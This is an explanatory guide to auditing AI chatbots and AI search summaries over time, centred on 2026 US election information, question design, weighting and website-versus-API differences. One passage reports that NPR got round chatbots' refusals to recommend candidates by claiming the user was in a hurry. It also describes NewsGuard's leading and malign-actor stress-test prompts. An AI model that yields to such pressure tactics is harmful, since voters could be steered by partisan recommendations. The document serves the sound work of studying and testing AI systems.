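# How to audit the answers of AI search engines and chatbots over time

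## What is an audit of an AI assistant, and why repeat it?

An audit of an AI assistant is a study that puts controlled questions to the assistant from outside and analyses the answers. AI assistants are systems that answer questions in prose. They include chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and AI features of search engines, such as AI Overviews, the written summaries that Google places above its ordinary results. Newsrooms, campaign groups and universities run audits to find out what these systems tell the public about elections, health or the news. Audits are difficult because an assistant can answer the same question differently from one minute to the next and from one person to the next.

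Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the Dewey Square Group, a consultancy, put voters' questions to seven AI assistants for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR reporting, Anthropic's chatbot Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones.

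That answer shows that the error can happen, but not whether Claude would have repeated it a minute later in a new conversation, whether voters elsewhere in Michigan or with a long chat history would have read the same date, or whether the error lasted an afternoon or the whole registration period. It also doesn't show what caused the error, because an out-of-date web page, a badly chosen search and a misreading of a good page would all look the same on the screen.

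A chatbot's answer often depends on how the question is worded. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, is based on 2,400 answers about US elections from six models. Utah, one of its cases, asks postal voters for four identifying digits but still counts a ballot without them if the signature matches. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. When they asked three broader questions about postal voting, only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the digits, and only 4 of those 9 explained that a matching signature is enough. An auditor who asked only the direct question would have concluded that chatbots usually explain the rule. The researchers ran each prompt only once, so they describe their results as "a single snapshot".

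### Where the method comes from

Audits of AI assistants descend from field experiments on discrimination, not from accounting. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed audits to detect racial bias in housing, as Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues recount in *Auditing Algorithms* (2014). In some audits, trained testers apply in person for a job or a mortgage. In others, researchers send matched fictitious letters or CVs, which isolates the cause better because two human testers always differ in more than the trait under study. In the best-known CV experiment, by Bertrand and Mullainathan in 2004, applicants with white-sounding names received 50% more calls for interview than applicants with Black-sounding names. A single rejected application could not have revealed this difference, because an employer may ignore any one CV for many reasons.

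An audit of an algorithm can start with one odd result. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Harvard professor Latanya Sweeney searched for her own name on Google and found an advertisement falsely suggesting that she had an arrest record. A search for a colleague's name brought up a neutral advertisement from the same company. Her first search was only enough to raise a suspicion about the system, so Sweeney collected the advertisements for more than 2,000 names. She found that they were up to 25% more likely to suggest an arrest when the name sounded Black.

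Metaxa and colleagues distinguish audits from other testing partly because an audit's result appears only in aggregate, while a software test passes or fails case by case. Auditors also work from outside the company, often without its consent, and study the system's output rather than the user's reaction to it.

Sandvig and colleagues sorted the possible audits of internet platforms into five designs:

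- In a code audit, researchers read the algorithm itself. Sandvig and colleagues expected little from this, because companies guard their code and even published code may not reveal how a system behaves until somebody runs it on real data.
- In a noninvasive user audit, researchers ask users what they saw, or collect their searches with consent. This leaves the platform undisturbed, but the researchers cannot vary anything, and people misremember.
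- In a scraping audit, a script sends repeated queries and stores the replies, without acting like an ordinary user.
- In a sock puppet audit, the script does act like a user. Researchers create false accounts that imitate kinds of people and vary the trait that interests them.
- In a crowdsourced audit, paid or volunteer humans take the place of the false accounts and run searches that the researchers have set.

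Sandvig and colleagues thought the crowdsourced design was the most promising, largely because of US computer-misuse law. Researchers who used scripts or false accounts risked breaking it, while people they paid to type the same searches seemed unlikely to do so.

These designs still fit audits of AI assistants. De la Fuente and colleagues in effect ran a scraping audit of five of their six models, since their script sent prompts through an API, the interface that lets software query a model. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), a study of ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries by a US organisation, included something close to a sock puppet: a Google account with a history of browsing election-sceptic material. Scripts and sock puppets give the auditor more control over the conditions but are less realistic than studying real users, and no design offers both full control and full realism.

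### From question to answer

Suppose a voter asks an assistant for the registration deadline in Harrison County. The question passes through several systems before the voter gets an answer, and any of them can change without notice.

The assistant receives the question along with the user's approximate location and, for someone with an account, perhaps stored facts and earlier chats. It can use these to work out which Harrison County the voter means. Kris Warner, West Virginia's secretary of state, pointed out in ABC News' *Should you ask AI about voting?* (2026) that seven other states also have a Harrison County. The same question can therefore get a different answer because of a different network connection or a remark in an earlier chat.

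An AI assistant's provider gives it hidden instructions, called the system prompt, which can govern anything from tone to the handling of political topics. Providers can change these instructions on any day. Metaxa and Engler note in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (2026) that providers are inconsistent about disclosing these changes.

Next the model decides whether to search the web and, if so, writes its own queries. It may word them differently each time and so get different pages. Skipping the search is a bigger problem. De la Fuente and colleagues kept web search on throughout, but some answers cited no source, probably because the model had not searched. Only a third of those answers were complete.

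Retrieval is the step in which the assistant runs its queries against an index, a stored collection of web pages, and selects a few pages to work from. A stored page can be out of date if a rule has changed since it was saved. According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters*, an answer about polling places is right only if the most recently cached source is right. Outdated pages probably also explain an error about Arizona. Five of the six models in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* told voters that they had five business days after the election to correct a mismatched signature, but the law for 2026 allows five calendar days. Because the models come from competing developers, de la Fuente and colleagues suspect that the cause is a lack of current pages that the models can find, more than a failure in each model. If they are right, an election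 office could fix the error by improving its website, and an auditor who saw the answers improve might wrongly credit the companies.

The model generates its answer piece by piece from the question, the instructions and the retrieved pages, with some randomness in each choice. Two identical requests can therefore produce different wording and sometimes a different date. The provider may also have adjusted the model since last week without changing its name.

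Filters can block a question before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) explains that some safeguards are part of the model and others are separate programs. The paper's AI Watchman system has detected changes in refusals that no company had announced.

The display can also change, because companies sometimes give a topic special treatment. Richardson, in *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, writes that Google is adding official data, including registration deadlines, to its AI search features and the Gemini app. A change in display can also disrupt an audit already under way. Around 2 February 2026, while States United was collecting data, Google began to replace its written summaries for election questions with a list of links. Answers in the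 unpersonalised sessions had averaged 224.5 words, and the new format contained nine. On some later days the summaries returned and then disappeared again, and spot checks on other topics still produced them. States United had created an election-sceptic account to test its effect on the answers, but could not separate that effect from the effect of the new format, because all 79 of the account's answers dated from the day of the change or later.

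### The case for continuous monitoring

Metaxa and Engler sum up these difficulties as four attributes of assistants. Assistants are dynamic, because randomness, fresh web content, silent model updates and new instructions all change the answers, even over short periods. They are ephemeral, because an AI Overview disappears when the user closes the page, as does a ChatGPT conversation without a login. They are embedded in larger products, so two services that advertise the same model can behave differently if their filters or other software differ, and an assistant that runs on a phone may use a smaller model than one in a data centre. They are also personalised, increasingly so since OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory across conversations in 2024 and most of its rivals followed.

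Metaxa and Engler conclude that longitudinal monitoring should replace one-off audits, with an automated system asking about a wide range of topics daily or weekly and keeping every answer. Of the four attributes, embedding and personalisation are mainly reasons to test more products and more kinds of account, which an auditor could do in a single week. The argument for repeating the questions rests on the other two, and ephemerality is the harder of these to work around. Researchers cannot find out what an assistant would have answered last month to a question that nobody asked it. A court or an election office can learn in December what voters read in October only if somebody asked the questions and saved the replies at the time.

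Continuous monitoring is expensive, as Metaxa and Engler concede, and some questions do not need it. Lepper (2026) reports that the think tank Demos tested AI tools on a single day before the 2026 Scottish election and found factual errors in more than a third of the answers. The test was a useful warning about that day, but it cannot show whether the tools were getting better or worse as polling day approached.

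Results from one-off audits are also hard to combine. Four audits of answers about US elections in 2026 found error rates ranging from zero to more than a third. The company Forum AI found the highest rate, in a study described in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

| Audit | Date | Systems | Answers with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United | January and February 2026 | ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries | 0% |
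| De la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | Six models | 12% outdated or inaccurate (voter questions in English) |
| Dewey Square Group, via Bot Mutiny | October 2026 | Seven assistants | 13.9% outdated or inaccurate |
| Forum AI, via Bloomberg Government | Published May 2026 | Four chatbots | Nearly 36% with at least one factual error |

These figures do not contradict one another, because the auditors chose different questions, systems and dates, and probably used different standards for a correct answer. For the same reasons, the table is not evidence of a trend.

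Even a repeated audit can mislead if its design changes between rounds. States United found errors in 6.9% of Google's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's in autumn 2025, and none in either a few months later. It treats the fall as real progress, which it may well be, but part of the fall could come from the change in questions and places. States United asked three questions about six states in the first round and a longer list about three states in the second. Comparing only the three questions and three states that both rounds shared would be a fairer test.

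### Stable, reproducible, representative

An error like the one about Michigan may deserve a headline, a correction or a complaint to the company, depending on three properties that each need their own evidence.

An error is stable if it recurs across repeats and across days. A repeat is the same question asked again under the same conditions in a new conversation. An error that appears once in fifty repeats is not stable, though an assistant with millions of users may still show it to many people.

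An error is reproducible if other people can get it under stated conditions. Those conditions must include everything that can change the answer: the exact wording of the question, the product and model, the date, the location, the state of the account and whether web search was on. Because assistants' answers are partly random, a second team should expect a similar error rate but not necessarily the same sentence.

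An error is representative if it reflects what users encounter. De la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge that their data are limited in this respect. They sent most prompts through APIs, which may lack the instructions and election safeguards of the consumer apps, and no prompt included an account's memory or an earlier conversation. They also chose their ten states partly because of recent rule changes and lawsuits, so they ask readers not to treat the results as a national estimate.

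An error can have one of these properties and lack another. For example, a script may get the same wrong deadline from an API every day for a month, and any other team running the script may get it too, while the app's users see the correct date from an official feed. That error is stable and reproducible but not representative. An error can also be representative but hard to reproduce. If every user has a one-in-ten chance of getting the wrong deadline in a conversation, most people who check a report of the error will see a correct answer and may conclude that the company has fixed the problem.

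## Which questions should be asked, and whose use do they represent?

An assistant's error rate depends on which questions it is asked. An assistant can, on the same day, get nearly every registration deadline right and fail most questions about a rule that changed in the spring, so "12% of answers were wrong" means little unless the reader knows what the auditor asked. The choice of questions should follow from the audit's purpose. Auditors who want to estimate how often ordinary users get a wrong answer need questions in roughly the proportions in which people ask them. If they want to know how badly an assistant can fail, they need hard or hostile questions that few people may ever ask.

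In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), Grossman, Liu and colleagues measured how much the choice of queries can matter. In December 2025 they sent Google 11,500 queries from nine sets and recorded whether an AI Overview appeared. They tested queries about politicians and trending topics separately.

| Kind of query | Example | Searches with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|
| Long explanatory questions from Reddit | how a protein switches on or off | 94.6% |
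| Members of Congress and their rivals | what a named politician is known for | 93.8% |
| Short factual questions | when was the first cell phone call made | 86.2% |
| The same questions as keywords | first cell phone call | 76.5% |
| Real searches (ORCAS) | public aid office locations | 51.5% |
| Shopping searches from Amazon | star lamp projector galaxy | 17.4% |
| Trending topics | who won a boxing match | 8.1% |

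Across all 11,500 queries the figure was 65.6%, but it mostly reflects how many queries came from each set. If there had been 5,000 explanatory questions and 1,000 real searches, instead of the reverse, it would have been about 81%. Grossman and colleagues treat 51.5% as the best estimate for real searches.

An AI Overview can mislead only people who see it, so the rate at which searchers encounter errors also depends on how often overviews appear. If 10% of overviews were wrong whatever the topic, more than nine in 100 explanatory searches would show a wrong overview, compared with fewer than two in 100 shopping searches. Auditors should therefore report errors per search as well as errors per overview.

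### Where the questions come from

Logs of real searches come closest to a neutral sample. ORCAS is a public collection of queries typed into Microsoft's search engine Bing. It includes plain, low-effort searches that no researcher would think to write, and people entered about 15% of the ORCAS queries in the Google test only to reach a particular website. But Microsoft released the collection in 2020, so it has nothing on current events. Microsoft also left out rare queries to protect privacy, and an assistant may well be weakest on those. People also type fragments into a search box, while they often tell a chatbot about their situation.

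Chat logs contain real requests to an assistant, with real follow-ups. The best-known public collection, WildChat, has about a million conversations, which researchers gathered by offering free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to record. But users found the chatbot on a site for software developers and knew they were being recorded, so the collection probably has too many programming questions and too few embarrassing medical ones. Researchers can also ask volunteers to donate their chat histories, but volunteers differ from other users and can withhold whatever they like.

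The companies have much better logs but publish little from them. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics on Election Day, and more than 5% were about elections or voting. Most of these users wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. Those asking about judicial races and ballot measures were much more likely to want help deciding how to vote. These findings can help auditors choose topics, but they cover only one company's users, and outsiders cannot check them.

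Google's autocomplete suggestions are an easy-to-obtain substitute for logs. Innovating for the Public Good (2026), in *Fake Polls, Misleading AI Answers*, says it used them to choose its election questions. The suggestions are current and in the public's own words, but they don't include counts, and they depend on the first words the researcher types. Google's policy is also to remove some suggestions about elections.

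Experts write questions that would not appear in logs, especially about rules that have just changed. De la Fuente and colleagues consulted current and former election officials and wrote 15 voter questions for each of ten states. Seven were nearly the same in every state, and eight covered the state's own procedures. Because experts know which topics are likely to produce wrong answers, their questions tend to be harder than those in ordinary use. They can also contain officials' terms that few voters would choose, as in an Arizona question that asks how to "cure" a provisional ballot.

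A language model can write thousands of questions in minutes. Grossman and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to write 2,000 of their queries, including the keyword versions of the factual questions, and two of the researchers read 50 to check that the topic had not changed. Generated queries work well for a controlled comparison, since the keyword versions differ from the originals only in form, but they are a poor basis for claims about users, because models tend to write tidier questions than people do. Gemini was also one of the systems under test, so the questions it wrote may have favored it.

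### Questions built around a falsehood

Some auditors start from a claim they know is false and see whether the assistant repeats it. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, regularly runs such an audit. It takes false claims spreading online that month and puts them to the leading chatbots in three ways, which its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* calls innocent, leading and malign-actor prompts. For example, if the false claim were that a county had moved its election to Wednesday, NewsGuard might ask whether the date had changed (innocent), assume the change and ask why officials made it (leading), and request a news article announcing the new date (malign actor).

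The latest figures that The Next Web gave in May 2026 were from August 2025, when ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in NewsGuard's tests, up from 18% a year before. This figure measures vulnerability to known falsehoods. It doesn't measure how often ordinary users are misled, because NewsGuard tests only topics on which a falsehood is already in circulation and mixes honest questions with attempts at manipulation. As an invented example, if the three wordings count equally, chatbots that repeated the claim in 10% of innocent, 30% of leading and 65% of malign conversations would score 35%. Chatbots that repeated it in 35% of each kind would get the same score but be far more dangerous to an honest user.

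NewsGuard defends its leading and malign prompts as "a feature, not a bug". Some users come to a chatbot to have a belief confirmed, and propagandists use chatbots to write their material. NewsGuard cites the Pravda network, which published 3.6 million articles spreading 207 false claims in 2024, and argues that auditors should test hardest where bad actors are already at work. This is a convincing defence of stress-testing. But NewsGuard also writes that its three personas reflect the full range of user behaviour. An error rate depends more on how common each kind of use is than on the range covered, and NewsGuard's defence includes no data on how common each kind is.

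The choice of falsehoods matters as much as the wording. De la Fuente and colleagues asked six models leading questions about disputed election claims. The models refuted the claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones, and affirmed it in only 1% and 2%. These figures look much better than NewsGuard's, but most of the claims were old controversies, such as fraud in the 2020 election, and the models could draw on many articles by journalists debunking them. NewsGuard uses claims that are new that month, when models may find little besides the claim itself. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that their result may not extend to emerging or local rumours.

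The claims that assistants are expected to refute should also be false. Five of the six models failed to refute a North Carolina question about ballot harvesting, the practice of collecting other people's postal ballots. But one of the two North Carolina questions on this subject starts from the illegal harvesting that did take place in the state's 9th congressional district in 2018, which led officials to order a new election. An assistant that accepts this premise has not made a mistake, because the premise is true.

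NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared chatbots with search engines on how often they failed to challenge a false narrative in any way, a comparison that most such audits lack. The chatbots correctly debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. Without a search baseline, readers cannot tell whether falling short in about a quarter of answers is worse than what they would have found by searching.

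### Two audits of the same election

Dewey Square's 13.9% error rate for questions about voting logistics is close to the 12% that de la Fuente and colleagues found in English, but probably by coincidence. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) report in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that Dewey Square used autocomplete suggestions verbatim and covered 63 close races for the House, the Senate and governorships. De la Fuente and colleagues wrote their own questions and deliberately chose difficult states, a choice that should raise their error rate.

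De la Fuente and colleagues also tested before the companies had finished their election preparations, and say their data may not show improvements from Anthropic's and OpenAI's partnerships with the nonprofit Democracy Works. Only ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini appear in both audits. Dewey Square also tested Copilot, Perplexity and two of Google's search features, while de la Fuente and colleagues tested Grok, DeepSeek and Meta's Muse Spark.

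The choice of systems alone could move the average by several points. On voting questions, Dewey Square found Claude wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. De la Fuente and colleagues rated 89% of GPT-5.5's English answers accurate and complete, against 64% for Claude's Sonnet 4.6. The two results for Claude may not be comparable, because the 36% of Sonnet answers that fell short include correct but incomplete ones, which Dewey Square's one in three does not seem to count.

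Each audit also produces several figures that could serve as the headline. De la Fuente and colleagues found 29% of English answers flawed in some way, but in more than half of these the core answer was right and the problem was a missing or unclear detail. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported that nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated, which appears to be the same 29%. A journalist writing about Dewey Square's October sample could report the 13.9%, the 5.9% of voting answers that could make someone miss a deadline or go to vote on the wrong day, or the 5.1% of all answers that contained a clear factual error.

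Forum AI's study allows an even wider choice of failure rates. Bloomberg Government reports that answers about elections failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection" 90% of the time, but only about 36% contained a factual error. *Voters are using AI to fact check*, a newsletter by one of Forum AI's experts, describes this result as the tools getting it wrong "nearly every time". That is fair only if a badly chosen source makes an answer wrong.

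Adding topics to an audit can lower its overall error rate and still uncover new kinds of error. Besides voting logistics, Dewey Square asked who was likely to win, what candidates stood for and what their opponents said about them. Those questions helped bring the overall error rate below the rate for voting logistics, but they also exposed a problem that questions about deadlines would have missed. In October, a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted making up its survey data, and Innovating for the Public Good found the firm's polls in AI answers about 15 races.

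The companies mostly objected that the tests did not represent ordinary use. Bot Mutiny reports that NPR covered Dewey Square's results and also ran its own test, in which it pressed five chatbots to say whom to vote for. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that an experiment designed to elicit a particular response "is not representative of how most voters use ChatGPT". Anthropic said that requests for a voting choice appeared in about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in one week of September. Both objections are reasonable if NPR's test is treated as an estimate of everyday use, but they don't undermine its finding that a user can get round the refusals. They are also weak objections to the registration questions, since helping people to register is among the uses that Anthropic itself describes.

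Anthropic also objected that Dewey Square had collected some answers through an API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. Innovating for the Public Good replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers internally and found them comparable.

An auditor can prevent some of these disputes by publishing the questions. De la Fuente and colleagues print their full list in both languages, so anyone can judge whether a voter would ask such things. When Forum AI's results came out, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company would welcome a chance to review the underlying data, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). However, a company could fix its answers to the published questions and nothing else. An auditor who plans further waves can guard against this by holding back some similar questions and checking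 whether the answers to both sets improve together.

### Wordings, languages and follow-up questions

People ask for the same fact in many ways, so the results of an audit that uses one wording may depend on that wording. Grossman and colleagues tested this with edits that should make no difference, such as changing "what is" to "what's" or "United States" to "U.S.", or adding or removing a question mark. They compared the lists of sources using rank-biased overlap, a score from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top of the list. For AI Overviews, the score was 0.69 between two runs of the same query, but only 0.49 between the original and edited queries. For Gemini, the score barely changed, from 0.52 to 0.50, because its sources already varied so much between identical runs. Auditors can therefore judge the effect of a new wording only by comparing it with the noise floor, the amount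 by which answers differ when nothing has changed. For both systems, answers with more similar sources also had more similar text.

Auditors can ask each question in several versions. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) combined 573 hand-written questions with 22 variations of the prompt, for a total of more than 12,000 queries. But 22 versions of a question about postal voting still cover only one rule, and if the assistant has that rule wrong, it will get most of them wrong. The versions should therefore count together as one question, and for a fixed budget, adding a topic is usually more useful than adding a paraphrase (the section on repeats covers the statistics).

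The language of a question can affect how accurate and complete the answer is. In the study by de la Fuente and colleagues, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish, while the outdated or inaccurate share rose from 12% to 18%. Most of the gap came from omissions. When asked the simple question of whether one can vote by mail, the models gave complete and accurate answers 77% of the time in English and 42% in Spanish. The share also fell in states where the models did well in English, such as Minnesota, where it went from 77% to 50%. An auditor who translates a question set should have a native speaker check it, because a stiff or ambiguous translation could itself cause a gap.

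Dewey Square found a different problem when it asked four questions in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. In Spanish, 32% of requests ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% in English. The error rate therefore depends on whether it is calculated from questions or answers. If 100 Spanish questions bring 68 answers and ten of those are wrong, the rate is 10% of questions but almost 15% of answers. With ten mistakes in 86 English answers, the rate is still 10% of questions but under 12% of answers. The auditor should report non-answers separately, because a voter who gets no answer has a different problem from one who gets a wrong date.

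Most audits stop after one question, although real users often ask more. According to Bot Mutiny, all five chatbots in NPR's test at first declined to recommend candidates in New York races. NPR then got round most of the refusals by saying that the user was in a hurry. After two or three prompts, four of the five gave lists of candidates to the liberal and conservative personas, though none did so for the independent one. An audit of first answers alone would have found that all five chatbots refused. De la Fuente and colleagues call their own results on false claims an encouraging best case because a longer argument might overcome a model's resistance.

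Follow-up questions are harder to standardise because what a user would naturally ask next depends on the first answer. A fixed script ("Are you sure?", then "I'm in a hurry, just give me the date") keeps conversations comparable but sometimes sounds odd. A language model playing the user sounds more natural but adds randomness to the audit. The fixed script is probably better for most purposes, with separate error rates for the first and last answers.

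### Weighting by how often people ask

An auditor who knows roughly how often people ask each question can correct an unrepresentative set of questions afterwards by multiplying each question's error rate by its share of use and adding up the results. The weighted error rate is the sum of *wᵢeᵢ*, where *eᵢ* is the share of wrong answers to question *i*, *wᵢ* is that question's share of everything people ask, and the values of *wᵢ* add up to 1. Here is an invented audit of four questions with 100 answers to each.

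| Question | Share of use | Wrong answers | Contribution (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When is the registration deadline? | 50% | 6% | 3.0 |
| Where do I vote? | 35% | 10% | 3.5 |
| Can someone else return my ballot? | 12% | 20% | 2.4 |
| How long do I have to fix a mismatched signature? | 3% | 60% | 1.8 |

The plain average of the four error rates is 24%, but that describes only the auditor's list of questions. Users would encounter the weighted rate of 10.7% if the shares are right.

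Each question's share of use can change while the answers stay the same. Suppose that in election week, as officials begin to reject ballots, the signature question rises to 23% of use and the registration question falls to 30%. The weighted rate doubles to 21.5%, although the assistant is as good as before. An auditor who compares waves should therefore use the same weights throughout and show the effect of updated weights separately.

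The same correction applies to products. Evertune, a marketing company that tracks AI answers, reports in *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms* that 70–85% of the people who asked about the parties or the midterms did so on ChatGPT. Dewey Square's rates for ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude average about 23% if all three count equally, but would average about 13% if ChatGPT had 85% of the use and the other two shared the rest.

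Good weights are scarce. *LLM Civic Discourse Convening*, a primer for a research meeting, calls for large studies of how people use chatbots, because monitoring is only meaningful if it reflects real use. For now, auditors must piece the shares together from company posts, marketing panels and polls, which often measure different things. In the poll described in *Voters are using AI to fact check*, the most popular political uses were summarising news or political topics (44%) and checking claims (43%), among people who had used or might use AI for political information. When the shares are this uncertain, it is better to calculate the rate under two or three plausible sets of weights and publish the range.

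Frequency is also a poor guide to harm. The signature question makes up 3% of use in the example, but a wrong answer to it may keep a voter's ballot from being counted. Errors on that question barely change the weighted error rate, so the auditor should report the error rate for each question alongside it.

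## Should the auditor ask through the website, the app or the API?

Even well-chosen questions can give misleading results if the auditor sends them through a channel that few people use. A question can reach ChatGPT through its website, phone app or API, and the answer may depend on which one the auditor uses. Anthropic objected to Dewey Square's election audit partly for this reason. In 2026, four research groups published direct comparisons of chatbot websites with APIs, and all four found differences, especially in the sources that answers cite and in long conversations. Auditors who want to report what users read should therefore collect at least some answers from the website or app.

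### What each surface adds

On a website or in an app, the provider adds material of its own to a question before it reaches the model. Through an API, the model receives little beyond what the auditor's software sends. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, break both routes down into layers. These are the ones that matter most to an auditor:

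| Layer | Website or app | API |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | The provider's system prompt | None, unless the auditor writes some |
| Memory and earlier chats | Included if the user has them switched on | Only what the auditor sends |
| Model version | The provider chooses and may switch | The auditor names one |
| Web search and other tools | Can start automatically | Off unless the auditor requests them |
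| Randomness and reasoning effort | The provider chooses | The auditor can adjust some settings |
| Filters and display | Possible extra filters, then formatted text with links | Raw text |

Filters can stop a chatbot from answering a question. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025) shows filters blocking an election question on the websites of Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini in July 2024. An auditor who reached the same models without the filters might have recorded answers that no visitor to the websites could get.

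Some features exist only in the consumer product. *Challenges of Auditing* (Pu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT that has its own medical training and no equivalent in the API. It switches on when it detects a question about the user's health. When the researchers selected it by hand for 50 questions, it activated for only 42, and the other eight were all about someone else's health. OpenAI has also said that it may move sensitive conversations from one model to another. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found no indication that OpenAI does this with API requests.

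Most auditors use the API anyway, because it is much less work. Pu and colleagues explain that copying answers from a website by hand is closer to what consumers do, but is hard to do on a large scale or to keep up as models change. Even Wang and colleagues, who automated their website tests, could not practically ask all 28,659 questions in their six general tests, so they cut them to the 858 most informative. None of the four comparisons covered a phone app, so there is less evidence about apps than about websites.

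### The same questions on both surfaces

Wang and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They sent identical questions to seven systems (two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini) through both the website and the closest matching API. The questions came from nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with known answers, and covered subjects including school mathematics, science, common sense, specialist facts, social bias and flattery. The researchers asked each question five times on the website and five times through the API between March and May 2026.

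The API answers were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate than the website answers (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). They were also more consistent. Two API answers to the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.8% on the websites. An auditor who measures the noise floor through an API will therefore probably set it too low for the website.

All seven systems did worse on the website than through the API, by between 1.9 points (Gemini 3 Flash Thinking) and 4.6 points (GPT 5.4 Thinking). The gap varied far more on individual benchmarks. In the flattery test, where a model fails if it tells both sides of the same dispute that they are in the right, Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 72.6% of the time through the API and 44.2% on the website. A few scores were higher on the website. GPT 5.3 Instant, for example, scored 93.9% there on the social bias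 questions and 91.5% through the API. On the specialist facts, which are probably the closest to what an auditor of public information would ask, the systems averaged 49.9% through the API and 46.0% on the websites.

Switching surfaces can also change which assistant ranks first. Wang and colleagues ranked the seven systems on each surface within each benchmark, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation averaged 0.52 across benchmarks but was 0.96 on the specialist facts, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%. A large difference between two assistants in an API audit will probably also appear on their websites, but a difference of two or three points may not.

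Websites and APIs can give different results for reasons unrelated to the surface, and Wang and colleagues tried to control for five of them:

- Routing: a provider may send some accounts to a different version of the model. All requests came from one network, and each provider's accounts were on the same subscription plan. A separate check found no significant difference between accounts, although ChatGPT's three ranged from 90.7% to 93.9%.
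- Personalisation: the researchers switched off memory and chat history and began each trial in a browser with no stored data. The paper is inconsistent on whether every question also had a new conversation. A rerun that did give each question its own conversation produced similar scores for the two systems it covered.
- Tools: they disabled web search and other tools in ChatGPT and Claude. They could not switch off Gemini's search, so they began every Gemini question, on both surfaces, with a request not to use it. This is a weaker control, because a model can ignore a request.
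- Time: a provider might update a model between the website test and the API test. The software therefore held each question back until every session on both surfaces was ready, then released it to all of them within seconds.
- Format: website answers come with headings, links and labels. The researchers removed these and graded both sets of answers in the same way. A human check of 1,280 items agreed with the automatic reading of the answer 98.7% of the time.

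Synchronising requests is useful in any audit that compares surfaces, products or places. If an auditor runs the API test in the morning and the website test in the afternoon, any change caused by an update at noon will look like a difference between the surfaces.

Switching off search made the comparison cleaner but less relevant to audits of current facts, because an assistant often has to search to find a new deadline. All the accounts were paid, and ChatGPT's were on its Enterprise plan, so the 3.4 points may not apply to free users.

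### What the API's settings fail to reproduce

If matching the API's settings to the website's removed the differences between their answers, auditors could use the API in place of the website. Wang and colleagues tried matching the hidden instructions, randomness and reasoning effort.

To test the effect of hidden instructions, the researchers added publicly circulating versions of the providers' system prompts to the API requests for five systems. Agreement between API runs fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the websites' 94.8%. But the average accuracy gap between the API and the websites, ignoring its direction, barely changed, going from 6.5 points to 6.4. In some cases the match became much worse. On a test of completing everyday scenarios, GPT 5.3 Instant scored 91.3% on the website and 88.3% through the plain API, but only 63.0% through the API with the added prompt. The public versions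 may be incomplete or out of date, so the real instructions could still explain part of the gap.

The researchers varied randomness and reasoning effort for four models on two benchmarks. None of the randomness settings changed accuracy significantly, and reasoning effort did so in only one of eight comparisons.

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT's website answers through an API, so Dai and colleagues' AI Watchman approximates them by combining the company's separate moderation service with its API models. This is a reasonable way to check hundreds of topics every week. But when a monitor like this detects a new refusal, the auditor should confirm it on the website before reporting that it affects ChatGPT's users.

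### Different sources, similar advice

Pu and colleagues took 50 questions that patients had written to an online medical service and asked each one three times under every condition. With GPT-5.4 and web search on, they compared the sources cited in pairs of answers using Jaccard overlap, which is the number of sources two answers share divided by the number of different sources they cite in total. Two answers from the same surface (ChatGPT or the API) had an average overlap of 39% in the websites they cited, compared with 29.8% for a ChatGPT answer and an API answer. For individual pages, the overlap was 17–18% within a surface and 10.9% between the two. Most of the variation in sources is therefore noise that appears even when the surface stays the same.

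Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, found the same pattern in the answers themselves. They asked 401 multiple-choice questions about social bias and safety on ChatGPT's website, without logging in, and through the matching API. They asked each question three times with web search and three times without, and collected 4,812 answers within a week. On the bias questions without search, website and API answers disagreed 13% of the time. Repeated answers to the same question also disagreed 8.9% of the time within the API and 10% within the website, so only the extra three or four percentage points can be attributed to the difference between website and API.

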